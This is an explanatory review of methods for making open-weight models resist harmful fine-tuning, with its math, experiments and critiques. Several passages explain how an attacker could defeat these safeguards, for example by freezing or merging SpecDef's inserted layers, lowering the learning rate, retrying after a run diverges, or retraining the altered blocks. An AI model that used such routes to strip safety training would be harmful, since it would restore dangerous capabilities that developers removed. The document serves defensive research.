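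A more important gap is that the theorem covers each penalty separately, but the algorithm applies both in one update, along with the gradient of the benign loss. If the two covariances are equal, for example, both halves of the theorem hold, but no update can raise one condition number while lowering the other, because they are the same number. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees may not hold when the penalties are combined, and that the balance depends on the weights of the terms. They set these weights by matching the sizes of the two penalties' gradients and then trying small multiples. In one of their image experiments, the weight of $R_{\text{ill}}$ was $3 \times 10^8$ and that of $R_{\text{well}}$ was $3 \times 10^{-6}$, so anyone applying the method to a new model will probably have to search for new weights.

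### House prices and handwritten digits

To score a model, Zheng and colleagues define the relative immunization ratio (RIR):

$$\text{RIR} = \frac{\kappa_H(F)/\kappa_H(I)}{\kappa_P(F)/\kappa_P(I)}$$

The numerator is the factor by which the features multiply the condition number for the harmful data, and the denominator is the corresponding factor for the benign data. In the two-input example, the RIR is 4 divided by 1/4, or 16.

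The house-price experiment uses a public dataset with 79 inputs per house. Predicting the sale price of houses in one type of residential zone serves as the harmful task, and predicting the lot area of the other houses serves as the benign task. For the second experiment, Zheng and colleagues turned MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into ten two-way classification tasks and tested all 90 ordered pairs of a harmful and a benign task.

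They compared their method with three others: using $R_{\text{ill}}$ alone, minimizing the difference $\kappa_P - \kappa_H$ directly by gradient descent, and IMMA, an earlier immunization method for image generators.

| Method | House prices: harmful factor | Benign factor | RIR | MNIST: harmful factor | Benign factor | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R_{\text{ill}}$ alone | 90.0 | 72.4 | 1.2 | 14.8 | 8.7 | 1.9 |
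| IMMA | 7.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Direct optimization | 1.5 | 0.016 | 93 | 3.2 | 0.76 | 70 |
| Both penalties | 18.9 | 0.053 | 356 | 6.3 | 0.15 | 70 |

(The MNIST figures are averages over runs, so the average RIR doesn't equal the ratio of the other two averages.)

Using $R_{\text{ill}}$ alone makes everything ill-conditioned, so the benign penalty is needed. Direct optimization matches the full method's average on MNIST, but its results vary widely between runs (standard deviation 54), and it failed on 32 of the 90 pairs, while the full method succeeded on all 90.

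The RIR is a poor guide to how well a model is protected. Direct optimization scores 93 on house prices, yet it raises the harmful condition number by only about 50%. Nearly all of its score comes from making the benign task easier, which helps users but doesn't hinder an attacker. The full method scores 356 by making the harmful condition number 19 times larger and the benign one 19 times smaller, so an attacker needs at most about 19 times as many steps.

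The two-input example shows the same problem. With the features diag(4, 1), the benign condition number stays at 4, as the definition permits, and the harmful one rises to 64. The attacker then needs about 292 steps instead of 71, but the RIR is still 16.

The method's win is also unsurprising, because the score is built from the quantities the method optimizes. IMMA was designed for another purpose and doesn't target the condition number.

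Zheng and colleagues also ran the attack on the house-price data. They trained the final layer and tracked its squared distance from the best weights, as a fraction of its starting value. They used exact line search, which at each step chooses the learning rate that lowers the loss the most. With one fixed learning rate for all models, the comparison would depend partly on the scale of the features. If one model's features are 10 times as large as another's, its curvatures are 100 times as large, and a learning rate that suits the other model would make its training diverge even if the condition numbers are equal.

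Exact line search removes this effect and gives the attacker a well-tuned learning rate. For a quadratic loss with gradient $g$ and Hessian $H$, the chosen rate is

$$\eta = \frac{g^\top g}{g^\top H g}$$

On a bowl with two weights, from the worst starting point, this equals Goh's best constant rate. In the two-input example, the harmful task then takes 37 steps with the features and 9 without them. The slowdown is still about fourfold, so the attacker can't remove it by tuning the learning rate.

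In the house-price runs, the full method slowed convergence on the harmful task and sped it up on the benign one, compared with the raw inputs. Both effects were stronger than with direct optimization. This evidence doesn't rely on computing a condition number, but convergence was measured by distance in the weights, and an attacker cares about predictions. As in the bowl example, the sale-price predictions might have become good long before the weights converged.

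### Image classifiers trained on ImageNet

The theory assumes a linear feature extractor, so it doesn't cover deep networks. Zheng and colleagues still tested the method on two image classifiers, the small convolutional network ResNet18 and the vision transformer ViT. Both had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, which served as the benign task. The stand-ins for harmful data were Stanford Cars, which has 16,185 photographs of 196 car models, and Country211, where the classifier has to name the country where a picture was taken.

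Training changed only the last two convolutional blocks of ResNet18 and the last block of ViT, and it made two or three passes over the harmful dataset. The baseline here is the original network instead of raw inputs.

| Network | Harmful data | Harmful factor | Benign factor | RIR | ImageNet accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Cars | 2.4 | 0.70 | 3.5 | 68.24% to 62.36% |
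| ResNet18 | Country211 | 3.3 | 0.40 | 8.7 | 68.24% to 65.01% |
| ViT | Cars | 7.9 | 0.32 | 34.5 | 81.78% to 82.79% |
| ViT | Country211 | 20.9 | 0.70 | 41.3 | 81.78% to 83.17% |

The effects on ResNet18 are small. A harmful condition number 2.4 times as large would make the attack at most about 2.4 times as long, and the defender loses nearly 6 points of ImageNet accuracy. Not all of that loss comes from the penalties, since the other three methods also reduced ResNet18's accuracy with Cars, to between 63.57 and 63.84 percent. ViT's accuracy rose with nearly every method, so its gain probably comes from the extra training on ImageNet.

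The condition numbers here are rough estimates. To save memory, Zheng and colleagues computed them on 20 random groups of 100 images and averaged the results. A Hessian built from 100 images has at most 100 nonzero singular values, so each estimate leaves out at least 412 of ResNet18's 512 feature directions and 668 of ViT's 768. The missing directions may include the shallow ones that should slow the attacker on the full dataset.

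They also trained a final layer on Stanford Cars and plotted its test accuracy after each pass over the data. The networks immunized with both penalties had the lowest accuracy throughout, for ResNet18 and ViT alike. This result is the closest to what a defender wants to know, but it could mean either that training is slower or that the altered features contain less information about cars. Computing the best final layer for each network would distinguish the two explanations. If the best layer does equally well on the original and the immunized features, the defense has only delayed the attacker.

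### Other attacks and larger models

In the setting of the theory, the attacker doesn't need gradient descent. The squared error has an exact minimum,

$$w^* = H_H^{-1} F^\top X_H^\top Y$$

and with 512 or 768 features a laptop can solve this system in well under a second. A larger condition number makes the solution more sensitive to rounding, but a 20-fold increase costs only a little more than one decimal digit of precision, out of about 16 in 64-bit arithmetic. Classifiers usually train on a different loss with no such formula, but the final layer is small enough for methods that use the full Hessian. Slowing gradient descent matters much more when an attack involves too many weights for this.

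The experiments do not include attacks that fine-tune the whole network. Such attacks also change the features, so the Hessian covers all the weights and no longer stays fixed, and neither the definition nor the theorem applies. An attacker may be able to undo the immunization just by retraining the one or two blocks that the defender altered, and LoRA would make this possible with little compute. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the linear setting limits the practical value of their analysis, and in their slides they describe the work as a first step.

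They also didn't test any language models. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the method can't efficiently estimate the largest and smallest singular values at that scale. Their follow-up, BECON, estimates them from the gradients of small batches of harmful examples and adds a term that flattens the harmful loss around the released weights.

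## Rescaling weights without changing the model's output

SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, uses a formula to change some of a model's weight matrices so that the loss becomes much steeper in a few directions but the outputs stay the same. It needs no harmful data and no training. Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues presented the idea in a 2025 workshop paper, *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, as a lock against training on any task. Rosati and colleagues developed it further in 2026, in the same paper where they argue for curvature over traps and distance.

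### A bound from the weights alone

The defender needs some way to raise the sharpness of a model whose Hessian is too large to compute. Rosati and colleagues prove that the singular values of a single weight matrix can be enough. Take a network with three weight matrices,

$$f(x) = W_3^\top\,\phi\big(W_2\,\phi(W_1 x)\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the activation, a simple function that acts on each number separately. The Hessian of $f$ consists of blocks, one for each pair of weight matrices. The block for $W_1$ and $W_3$ describes how the slope in the weights of $W_3$ changes when the weights of $W_1$ move. Any such change has to pass through $W_2$ on the way, so the block is a product $A\,W_2^\top C$. The factor $A$ depends on the input and on the slopes of the first activations, and $C$ on the slopes of the second.

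No block can stretch a vector more than the whole Hessian can, so the sharpness is at least the largest singular value of any block. Writing $\sigma_r$ for the $r$-th largest singular value and $B$ for the weight matrix in the middle, the theorem states

$$\sigma_1(\nabla^2 \mathcal{L}) \;\ge\; \sigma_{r_1}(A)\,\sigma_1(B)\,\sigma_{r_2}(C)\,\cos\psi_1\cos\psi_2$$

for any choice of $r_1$ and $r_2$. If everything else on the right stays fixed, doubling the largest singular value of $B$ doubles the bound.

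The two cosines measure how closely the neighboring matrices align with the direction that $B$ stretches. Suppose $B$ stretches one direction by 1,000 and leaves the perpendicular direction alone, while $A$ keeps only the component of the result along one line. If that line is the stretched direction, the product has a singular value of 1,000. If the line is 60 degrees from the stretched direction, the singular value is about 500. At a right angle, it is 1, and the bound drops to zero. The defender controls $B$ but has little influence over $A$ and $C$, which depend on the data and the rest of the network.

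Rosati and colleagues checked the bound on networks with layers four numbers wide, small enough to compute the full Hessian, and averaged the results over 30 random initializations. In the three-layer network with the ordinary ReLU activation, the cosines averaged about 0.5. When they set the largest singular value of the middle matrix to 10, the bound averaged 3.4 and the true sharpness 7.8. At 1,000, the bound averaged 309 and the true sharpness 580. The bound was looser for a single attention layer, the building block of language models, where it was 261 and the true sharpness was 1,400. In both networks, the sharpness grew roughly in proportion to the singular value.

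They measured the curvature of the network's output here, and the training loss has a curvature of its own. For a squared error $\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(f - y)^2$ with target $y$, the Hessian has two parts:

$$\nabla^2 \mathcal{L} = \nabla f\,\nabla f^\top + (f - y)\,\nabla^2 f$$

The theorem covers the second part, which vanishes as the error $f - y$ goes to zero. Rosati and colleagues therefore restrict the theorem to examples that the model still gets badly wrong, as at the start of fine-tuning. But the first part can be large even at zero error, and in the simplest case it accounts for most of the steepness.

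A separate experiment measured the loss itself in small networks with singular values set between 1 and 50. Both the sharpness and the number of training steps rose with the singular value. The slowdown partly resulted from the experiment's design, because the experimenters set each learning rate to 0.1 divided by the measured sharpness.

### Multiplying singular values and cancelling the change

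Simply enlarging a singular value would wreck the model, so SpecDef adds a layer that undoes the enlargement. It starts from the singular value decomposition $W = U \Sigma V^\top$, which splits a matrix into a rotation $V^\top$, a stretch along each axis by the singular values in $\Sigma$, and another rotation $U$. For each selected matrix, the defender then does the following:

1. Multiply the $k$ largest singular values by a factor $\alpha$. If $\widetilde{\Sigma}$ holds the new values, the new matrix is $W' = U \widetilde{\Sigma} V^\top$.
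2. Insert a new linear layer directly after it, with the weights $W_c = U\,\Sigma\,\widetilde{\Sigma}^{-1}\,U^\top$.

The new layer shrinks the $k$ enlarged directions by the factor $\alpha$ and passes the others through. Together the two layers compute

$$W_c W' = U\,\Sigma\,\widetilde{\Sigma}^{-1}\,\widetilde{\Sigma}\,V^\top = W$$

For the matrix diag(3, 1) with $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 1000$, the new matrix is diag(3000, 1) and the inserted layer is diag(0.001, 1).

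Multiplying the correction into the next existing matrix would avoid adding a layer, but there is usually an activation function between the two matrices. Rosati and colleagues state that this works whenever the activation scales with its input, as ReLU does. In general, though, it works only if every singular value is multiplied by the same factor, because ReLU doesn't commute with a matrix that shrinks some directions and leaves others unchanged. In their experiments on large models, they add the extra layers.

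The procedure runs once, before release. It took less than 15 seconds for 10 layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI with about 20 billion weights. It took 20 seconds for 48 matrices of the image generator Stable Diffusion, compared with almost six minutes of training for IMMA.

### The scalar case

With one number per layer, all of this fits into a line. Let the output be $c \cdot a \cdot x$, where $a$ is the original weight and $c$ the inserted one, and let the input be $x = 1$. With a target of 2 and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(ca - 2)^2$, any pair with $ca = 2$ has zero error. The Hessian in $(a, c)$ is then

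$$\begin{pmatrix} c^2 & ca \\ ca & a^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its largest singular value is $a^2 + c^2$.

At $a = 2$ and $c = 1$ the sharpness is 5. Multiplying $a$ and dividing $c$ by $\alpha = 1{,}000$ gives $a = 2000$ and $c = 0.001$. The output is still 2, but the sharpness rises to about 4 million. It grows with the square of $\alpha$, faster than the theorem guarantees, and this growth comes entirely from the part of the Hessian that the theorem leaves out.

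A third weight elsewhere in the model, with a curvature of 1, would train at the same learning rate. If that rate is one over the sharpness, the weight's error shrinks by a fifth per step before the rescaling and takes 21 steps to fall to 1 percent of its starting value. After the rescaling, the rate has to be 1 in 4 million, and the same reduction takes about 18 million steps.

The loss is steep almost entirely along $c$. Moving $c$ by 0.001 doubles the output, while moving $a$ by 0.001 changes it by one millionth. SpecDef therefore slows only the learning that has to happen in other weights, and an attacker who can get what he wants by changing $c$ isn't slowed at all. For example, if he wants an output of 3, the gradient in $c$ is −2,000, and one step at the tiny new learning rate moves $c$ from 0.001 to 0.003, which produces that output.

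The steepness also depends on the inserted layer being trainable. If a weight $b$ comes before the pair and a weight $d$ comes after it, both equal to 1, the output is $d \cdot c \cdot a \cdot b \cdot x$. The mixed derivative for $b$ and $d$ is $ca$, which is 2 before and after the change. For $b$ and $c$ it is $da$, which rises from 2 to 2,000. The proof that SpecDef satisfies the theorem fails as written because it uses the first kind of block, where the enlarged matrix and the inserted one cancel. The argument works for the block that pairs an earlier matrix with the inserted layer, which is the one Rosati and colleagues measured. An attacker who freezes the inserted layer, or merges it back into its neighbor, avoids the added curvature.

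SpecDef changes the curvature in a way that helps the defender when an attacker trains all the weights. Rosati and colleagues computed the full Hessian of a toy classifier before and after applying SpecDef. Most directions stayed fairly flat and a few became extremely sharp, so the condition number rose along with $L$.

### Choosing the multiplier, the singular values and the layers

Rosati and colleagues suggest first setting $\alpha$ to the reciprocal of the smallest learning rate at which the undefended model still learns anything. For a rate of $10^{-6}$, that is one million. The defender then tries different values of $\alpha$ on test losses until training fails at every learning rate of concern. Much smaller values of $\alpha$ were enough in several of their experiments.

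The scalar case helps explain why the right value is hard to predict. Plain gradient descent at a rate of $10^{-6}$ becomes unstable once the sharpness exceeds 2 million, which happens at $a$ = 1,414. Adam's first steps instead move each weight by about the learning rate, however large the gradient is. A change of $10^{-6}$ in $c$ changes the output by one millionth of $a$, so $a$ has to be around a million before a single step shifts the output by 1. The reciprocal rule therefore fits Adam in this example but gives a much larger value than plain gradient descent requires.

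A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker, because it increases the effect of each step without yet making the steps unstable. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this for adaptive optimizers and say that they don't intend small multipliers as protection. In one of their own tests, they fine-tuned a model protected by an earlier defense, RepNoise, on BeaverTails at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. After 2,597 steps, only about 10 percent of its answers were harmful. When they added SpecDef at $\alpha$ = 1,000, the same attack raised the share of harmful answers above 60 percent in about 40 steps, and the model remained intact.

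Raising $k$, the number of singular values enlarged, makes it more likely that some of the enlarged directions line up with the neighboring matrices. In a relearning test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with $\alpha$ = 10,000 and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, enlarging one singular value did not stop the attack, which reached 61 percent on WMDP-Bio in 30 steps. Perplexity did not double in any of those runs, but it doubled in every run with the default $k$ = 25. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, no run diverged, even when every singular value was enlarged. On Stable Diffusion, the effect of $k$ was irregular, with better protection at 50 than at 100 or 250.

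The number of altered layers has a clearer effect. Rosati and colleagues attacked the same language model with BeaverTails three times per setting, at $\alpha$ = 1,000 and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. All three runs diverged with five or ten altered layers, but at least one did not with only one or two. At the lower learning rate of $10^{-6}$, altering ten layers still did not make every run diverge, although altering five layers with $\alpha$ = 5,000 did.

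Rosati and colleagues also altered one matrix at a time, with $\alpha$ = 10,000, to see which kind works best. The type of matrix mattered, but its depth in the network made little difference on average. Altering the attention layers' value or output matrices kept the rate of harmful answers after the attack at 6 percent or less at all three depths they tried. Altering the feed-forward "up" projection held the rate to 9 percent near the start of the network but left it at about 55 percent in the middle and near the end. Altering query or key matrices worked poorly. They say this is because these matrices are often rank-deficient, meaning some of their singular values are zero, which loosens the bound.

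These percentages can mislead because the classifier that counts harmful answers sometimes flags repetitive or garbled text, so a broken model can score high or low. The general SpecDef experiments on Llama use five layers chosen at random from the kinds that tend to work. This averages over some of these differences, but the protection varies from one draw to the next.

### Unchanged benchmarks and the need for precision

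SpecDef had little effect on the models' abilities. Rosati and colleagues compared the altered and original models on general knowledge, science questions and commonsense reasoning, at multipliers of 1,000, 100,000 and one billion. No score changed by more than one point. Eight of the twelve rose slightly and one fell. Perplexity changed by at most 0.02. These differences come from rounding, and would all be zero in exact arithmetic.

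Rounding is a bigger problem than these scores suggest. Take a 2 by 2 matrix with singular values $\alpha$ and 1 whose axes lie at 45 degrees:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \frac{\alpha+1}{2} & \frac{\alpha-1}{2} \\[2pt] \frac{\alpha-1}{2} & \frac{\alpha+1}{2} \end{pmatrix}$$

For $\alpha$ = 1,000, the entries are 500.5 and 499.5. In the 16-bit bfloat16 format, the numbers next to 500 are 498 and 502. All four entries therefore round to 500, and the matrix has singular values of 1,000 and 0. Rounding has erased the direction that SpecDef was supposed to leave unchanged, and the inserted layer can't restore it.

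The 32-bit format handles this case, since its numbers near 500 are about 0.00003 apart. With $\alpha$ at one billion, the format fails in the same way, because its numbers near 500 million are 32 apart. The models scored well at that multiplier, so the altered layers probably used 64-bit numbers, unless the models could do without whatever the rounding removed from five layers. A developer who publishes in bfloat16 would have to keep at least the altered layers in a larger format.

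### Image generators

Rosati and colleagues ran the image experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, after another method, ESD, had erased either nudity or Van Gogh's style from the model. The attacker tries to restore the erased material with LoRA. In the nudity test, the attacker trains on 50 images for 50 passes, and a detector then counts exposed body parts in about 200 images generated after training.

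The original model produced 346 detections and the erased one 59. After the attack, the erased model was back up to 311 without a defense and reached 128 with IMMA. The results for SpecDef, averaged over three runs, depended heavily on the settings:

| Multiplier $\alpha$ | 1 matrix altered | 5 matrices | 25 matrices | All 48 cross-attention matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 371 | 420 | 332 | 335 |
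| 1,000 | 408 | 230 | 138 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 313 | 271 | 0 | 0 |

(Cross-attention matrices are the ones through which the text prompt influences the picture.)

With $\alpha$ = 10,000 on all of them, the detector found nothing. With $\alpha$ = 100, there was no sign of protection. All four averages were above the undefended model's 311, though that may be partly chance, since the standard deviations range from 58 to 146 and the number of pictures with any nudity hardly changed (119 without a defense, between 109 and 123 with it).

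The erased model produced 59 detections before anyone attacked it, so a defense that only stopped the attacker from learning would leave the count near 59. The counts of zero suggest that the attack left the model unable to make recognizable pictures of people.

The Van Gogh test supports this reading. Rosati and colleagues attacked defended and undefended models in the same way, then scored how much less the defended model's pictures resembled the painter's style, with 0 percent meaning no protection. At a LoRA learning rate of $10^{-4}$, using DINO, a network for comparing images, IMMA scored 7 percent and SpecDef with $\alpha$ = 10,000 scored 44 percent. They report that in some settings where the defense succeeded, every picture came out black. At $\alpha$ = 1 million, the score was 77.19 percent for three different learning rates, as expected if all the outputs were the same black image.

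Lowering the learning rate let the attacker overcome SpecDef with $\alpha$ = 10,000. At $10^{-7}$, it scored −9 percent, meaning the style had come back completely. IMMA scored 55 percent at the same rate, probably because LoRA learns almost nothing in 50 passes at that rate. SpecDef's enlarged matrices apparently amplified updates that would otherwise have been too small to matter. SpecDef resisted at all five rates tested, from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-7}$, only when $\alpha$ was 1 million.

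### Broken models count as successes

The theory describes an attacker who lowers his learning rate to suit the sharpness and then needs an enormous number of steps, 18 million in the scalar case. The experiments mostly show an attacker who keeps his usual learning rate and destroys the model. In the language model tests, a run counts as a success for the defense if perplexity doubles before the attacker reaches 60 percent on his task. With a large enough $\alpha$, this had usually happened by the first check, after 10 steps.

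Rosati and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that an attacker wants a useful model, so a broken one is a failure. They take this idea from *Self-Destructing Models*. The argument is reasonable for a single run. A model that breaks would also be an obstacle for someone who fine-tunes with a standard recipe, sees the output turn to nonsense and gives up.

A more persistent attacker loses little when a run breaks after 10 steps, because he still has the original file and has learned that his learning rate was too high. A defense that made him train for 18 million steps would exhaust his computing budget, but after early divergence he can simply try again. To show that training is slow, an experiment has to find a learning rate at which the altered model doesn't diverge, then count the steps needed at that rate. The low-rate runs on Stable Diffusion come closest to such a test, and the attacker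 succeeded in them at $\alpha$ = 10,000.

### What honest users lose

SpecDef doesn't distinguish between harmful and harmless training. In the scalar case the sharpness at zero error is $a^2 + c^2$ whatever the target is, so a hospital that adapts the model to its records faces the same obstacle as an attacker. This was the goal in the workshop paper, which compared the lock to digital rights management, the technical locks on films and music, and to the laws against circumventing them. In the later paper, Rosati and colleagues list the block on all training as a limitation and suggest tying particular singular values to particular kinds of data, along the lines of Zheng and colleagues. The block alone would rule the method out for many developers, since fine-tuning is one of the main reasons people want open weights.

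The altered model is also larger. Each inserted layer is a square matrix with as many rows as the original layer has outputs, so its size grows with the square of that number. One of the eligible matrices in Llama-3.1-8B turns 4,096 numbers into 14,336 and has about 59 million weights. The layer inserted after it has about 206 million. Five such insertions would make the model about 13 percent larger. Altering every layer of SmolLM2, a small language model, took it from 360 million weights to 876 million. The extra layers also add computation every time the model runs, including for people who never train it.

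Finally, users can't compress the locked model. Many people can run open models on their own machines only because quantization, which stores each weight in 8 or even 4 bits, makes the files small enough. Rosati and colleagues tried quantization as a possible attack and found that it made the model numerically unstable right away. The 45-degree example shows why, since even 16 bits were too few at a multiplier of 1,000. An honest user could merge the inserted layers before quantizing, but merging removes the lock.

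## Flattening the harmful loss around the released weights

SpecDef makes the loss steeper, but several other defenses appear to flatten the harmful loss around the released weights, so that an attacker who starts there finds a gradient close to zero. Rosati and colleagues doubt that reducing the curvature alone can work, because a flatter loss allows larger stable learning rates. Flattening a whole bowl-shaped loss by a factor of 100 slows the attacker no more than steepening it does, because he can multiply his learning rate by 100.

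Nguyen and colleagues designed BECON to avoid this problem. It makes the gradient small where the attacker starts, but keeps the curvature in some directions high enough that the attacker can't compensate with a larger learning rate. Let $h$ be the harmful loss. If $h$ is convex, one step at learning rate $\eta$ lowers it by at most $\eta\|\nabla h\|^2$. Stable learning rates lie below $2/\sigma_{\max}$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the sharpness, so the loss falls by less than $2\|\nabla h\|^2/\sigma_{\max}$ per step. For a gradient of size 0.1 and a sharpness of 100, this bound is 0.0002.

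### Low curvature without a plateau

A plateau requires a small gradient, which low curvature alone does not guarantee. In the earlier example of a harmful prompt with two possible answers, $z$ is the score for refusing minus the score for complying, and $p$ is the probability of refusing. The slope of the harmful loss in $z$ is $p$. At $z = 5$ the curvature is only 0.007, but the slope is 0.993, so the loss is nearly a straight line descending toward the harmful answer.

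The gradient of the harmful loss with respect to the weights is $p$ times the gradient of $z$. A model that refuses reliably has a $p$ close to 1, so the defender has to shrink the gradient of $z$ by finding weights where small changes hardly affect the choice between the two answers.

### Bounds that include the gradient

Nguyen and colleagues prove an upper and a lower bound on the harmful loss that remains during an attack. They assume that every curvature lies between two positive numbers $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$, that the loss has a lowest value $h^*$, and that the attacker uses plain gradient descent on the full dataset. With $\kappa = \sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$, $q = 1 - 1/\kappa$ and $h_i$ for the loss after $i$ steps, the upper bound after $n$ steps is

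$$h_n - h^* \;\le\; q^{n}(h_0 - h^*) + \frac{(\sigma_{\max}\eta - 1)^2}{2\sigma_{\max}}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} q^{\,n-1-i}\,\|\nabla h_i\|^2$$

For $\kappa > 2$ and learning rates from $1/(\kappa\sigma_{\max})$ up to $2/\sigma_{\max}$, the lower bound is

$$h_n - h^* \;\ge\; q^{3n}(h_0 - h^*) - c\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} q^{3(n-1-i)}\,\|\nabla h_i\|^2$$

with $c = \left(\eta - \frac{1}{\kappa\sigma_{\max}}\right)\left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right)$, which is slightly less than $\eta$. A similar bound covers smaller rates. The lower bound rises when the condition number grows and when the gradients along the attacker's path shrink.

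(The published formulas start both sums at $i = 1$ and so leave out the gradient at the released weights, although the proof needs it. Without that term, the lower bound would put the loss of the bowl after one step from (1, 1) at 49 or more, and it is actually 0.49.)

The bowl shows what the gradient term adds, because its condition number is 100 at every starting point. Starting at (1, 1) with a learning rate of 1/100, the squared gradient is 10,001 and the lower bound after one step is about −50, which guarantees nothing. Starting at (0, 1), the squared gradient is 1 and the bound is 0.475, close to the true value of 0.490. Even from (0, 1), the bound drops below zero after about 40 steps, when 45 percent of the loss is left.

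The assumption of positive curvature is a larger problem. On a convex loss, the gap $h - h^*$ is at most the size of the gradient times the distance to the minimum. If the gradient at the released weights is 0.1 and the attacker wants to lower the loss by 3, he has to move the weights a distance of at least 30. But fine-tuning usually finds good weights nearby. The loss can only fall that far over a short distance from a plateau if the slope gets steeper along the way, which requires negative curvature somewhere, and the assumption rules that out.

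Downward curvature makes it easier to leave a plateau. If the curvature along the path is −10 and the learning rate is 0.01, every step multiplies the slope by 1.1. A slope of 0.001 grows to 1 in about 72 steps. Making the plateau ten times flatter adds only 24 more steps. The defender controls the gradient at release, but the lower bound also depends on the gradients at every later step.

### One harmful step as a penalty

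To create the plateau, BECON uses a penalty that closely resembles an earlier one from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*. They fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B either on harmful data alone or on harmless movie reviews. The harmful loss fell quickly in the first case and rose slightly in the second. They concluded that the defender should make each harmful step less effective, and added a simulated step to safety training:

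$$f(\theta) + \lambda\left[h(\theta) - h\!\left(\theta - \rho\,\frac{\nabla h(\theta)}{\|\nabla h(\theta)\|}\right)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the loss on harmful prompts paired with safe answers. The bracket is how much the harmful loss $h$ falls when the weights move a distance $\rho$ in the direction of steepest descent. For small $\rho$ this drop is about $\rho\|\nabla h\|$, so minimizing it shrinks the harmful gradient. Huang and colleagues treat the simulated shift as a constant when they differentiate, so each update needs three gradients: one for the safety data and two for the harmful data, at the current and shifted weights.

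BECON adds a weight for each example, proportional to $e^{\Delta_i/\tau}$, where $\Delta_i$ is the change in the example's loss under the shift and $\tau = 0.5$ in the main experiments. If the losses of two examples change by 0.5 and 0.1, their weights are 0.69 and 0.31, so the optimizer concentrates on the first, which a harmful step affects more.

The penalty can work against the defender. Its gradient is roughly $\rho$ times the Hessian applied to the unit gradient of the harmful loss. Wherever the harmful loss curves upward along its gradient, reducing the penalty also reduces that loss. In the bowl at (1, 1), for example, the penalty pushes the weights toward the bottom, where the gradient vanishes because the harmful training is complete. The safety loss $f$ has to prevent the weights from moving there.

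Nguyen and colleagues found that, before any attack, the model immunized with BECON gave harmful answers to 0.67 percent of test questions, compared with 0.81 percent after ordinary safety training. They also point out that on a strongly convex loss, a small gradient proves that the model is close to the minimum only if $\sigma_{\min}$ is not too small, and BECON deliberately reduces $\sigma_{\min}$.

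### The same penalty in Antibody and in unlearning

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, an ICLR paper with the same lead author as BECON, describe the bracket as the sharpness of the harmful loss. (This is a different meaning from the largest curvature: it is the most that the loss can fall within a ball of radius $\rho$.) They look for the safest model among those where this quantity is lowest, and adjust the strength of the penalty at every step. If $g_f$ is the gradient of the safety loss and $g_s$ that of the penalty, the update direction is

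$$g_f + \lambda_t\,g_s, \qquad \lambda_t = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{a_t - g_s^\top g_f}{\|g_s\|^2}\right\}$$

where $a_t$ sets the minimum progress on the penalty. When the safety gradient alone makes enough progress, $\lambda_t$ is zero. If the two conflict, as with $g_f = (1, 0)$, $g_s = (-0.5, 1)$ and $a_t = 0.125$, then $\lambda_t$ is 0.5 and the update direction is (0.75, 0.5), which just meets the minimum. With a constant $\lambda_t$, the method reduces to Booster.

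Antibody has another stage that gives harmful-looking examples less weight during fine-tuning itself. Only a company that runs the fine-tuning can use it.

Unlearning researchers reached the same penalty from another direction. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat relearning as a small change to the weights that undoes the unlearning as far as possible. They train the model to keep its forget loss low even after the worst such change:

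$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho}\ \ell_f(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model has lost the unwanted knowledge, and the retain loss $\ell_r$ is low when it has kept the rest. Sharpness-aware minimization, which other researchers developed to help models generalize to new data, is used to keep the forget loss low even under the worst small change to the weights. If the loss is approximated as linear, the worst change is a step of length $\rho$ along the gradient, and the objective for forgetting becomes roughly $\ell_f + \rho\|\nabla\ell_f\|$.

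If the attacker's loss is exactly the negative of the forget loss, so that $\ell_f = -h$, the connection to Booster is exact for this step:

$$\ell_f(\theta + \delta) = -h(\theta) + \left[h(\theta) - h\!\left(\theta - \rho\,\frac{\nabla h(\theta)}{\|\nabla h(\theta)\|}\right)\right]$$

The first term makes the model worse on the unwanted data, and the bracket is Booster's penalty. The forget losses used in practice are not exact negatives of the attacker's loss, so flattening one does not necessarily flatten the other. Fan and colleagues report that this method improves resistance on two unlearning benchmarks, as do other ways of smoothing the loss, such as averaging the weights over training. The gain was small in Rosati and colleagues' relearning tests. At a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, the attack took 73 steps against a model unlearned with the sharpness-aware method and 66 against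 one unlearned without it.

### Estimating curvature from a few gradients

BECON's other penalties are meant to increase the condition number. Because the full Hessian is impractical to compute, Nguyen and colleagues start from the Gauss-Newton matrix $J S J^\top$, where $J$ describes how the model's output scores change with the weights and $S$ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to those scores. This matrix leaves out the part of the Hessian that contains the network's second derivatives, which SpecDef's theorem relies on. Nguyen and colleagues say this part is often negligible, but its size depends on the model's error, and a model that refuses harmful requests has a large error on harmful answers.

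The Gauss-Newton matrix equals an average of products of gradients, provided the labels are drawn at random from the model's own predictions. BECON estimates it by splitting each batch of $B$ harmful examples into $K$ groups of $M$ and computing the average gradient $g_k$ of each group. The largest and smallest nonzero singular values of the estimate then satisfy

$$\sigma_{\max} \;\ge\; \frac{M^2}{B}\max_k\|g_k\|^2, \qquad \sigma_{\min} \;\le\; \frac{M^2}{B}\min_k\|g_k\|^2$$

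(The bound on $\sigma_{\min}$ assumes that the group gradients are linearly independent.) The ratio of the largest to the smallest squared gradient length is therefore a lower bound on the condition number of the estimate, which is the kind of bound the defender needs. It can be far below the actual condition number. For two groups with gradients (3, 0) and (3, 1), the squared lengths are 9 and 10, so the ratio is about 1.1, while the actual condition number is about 38.

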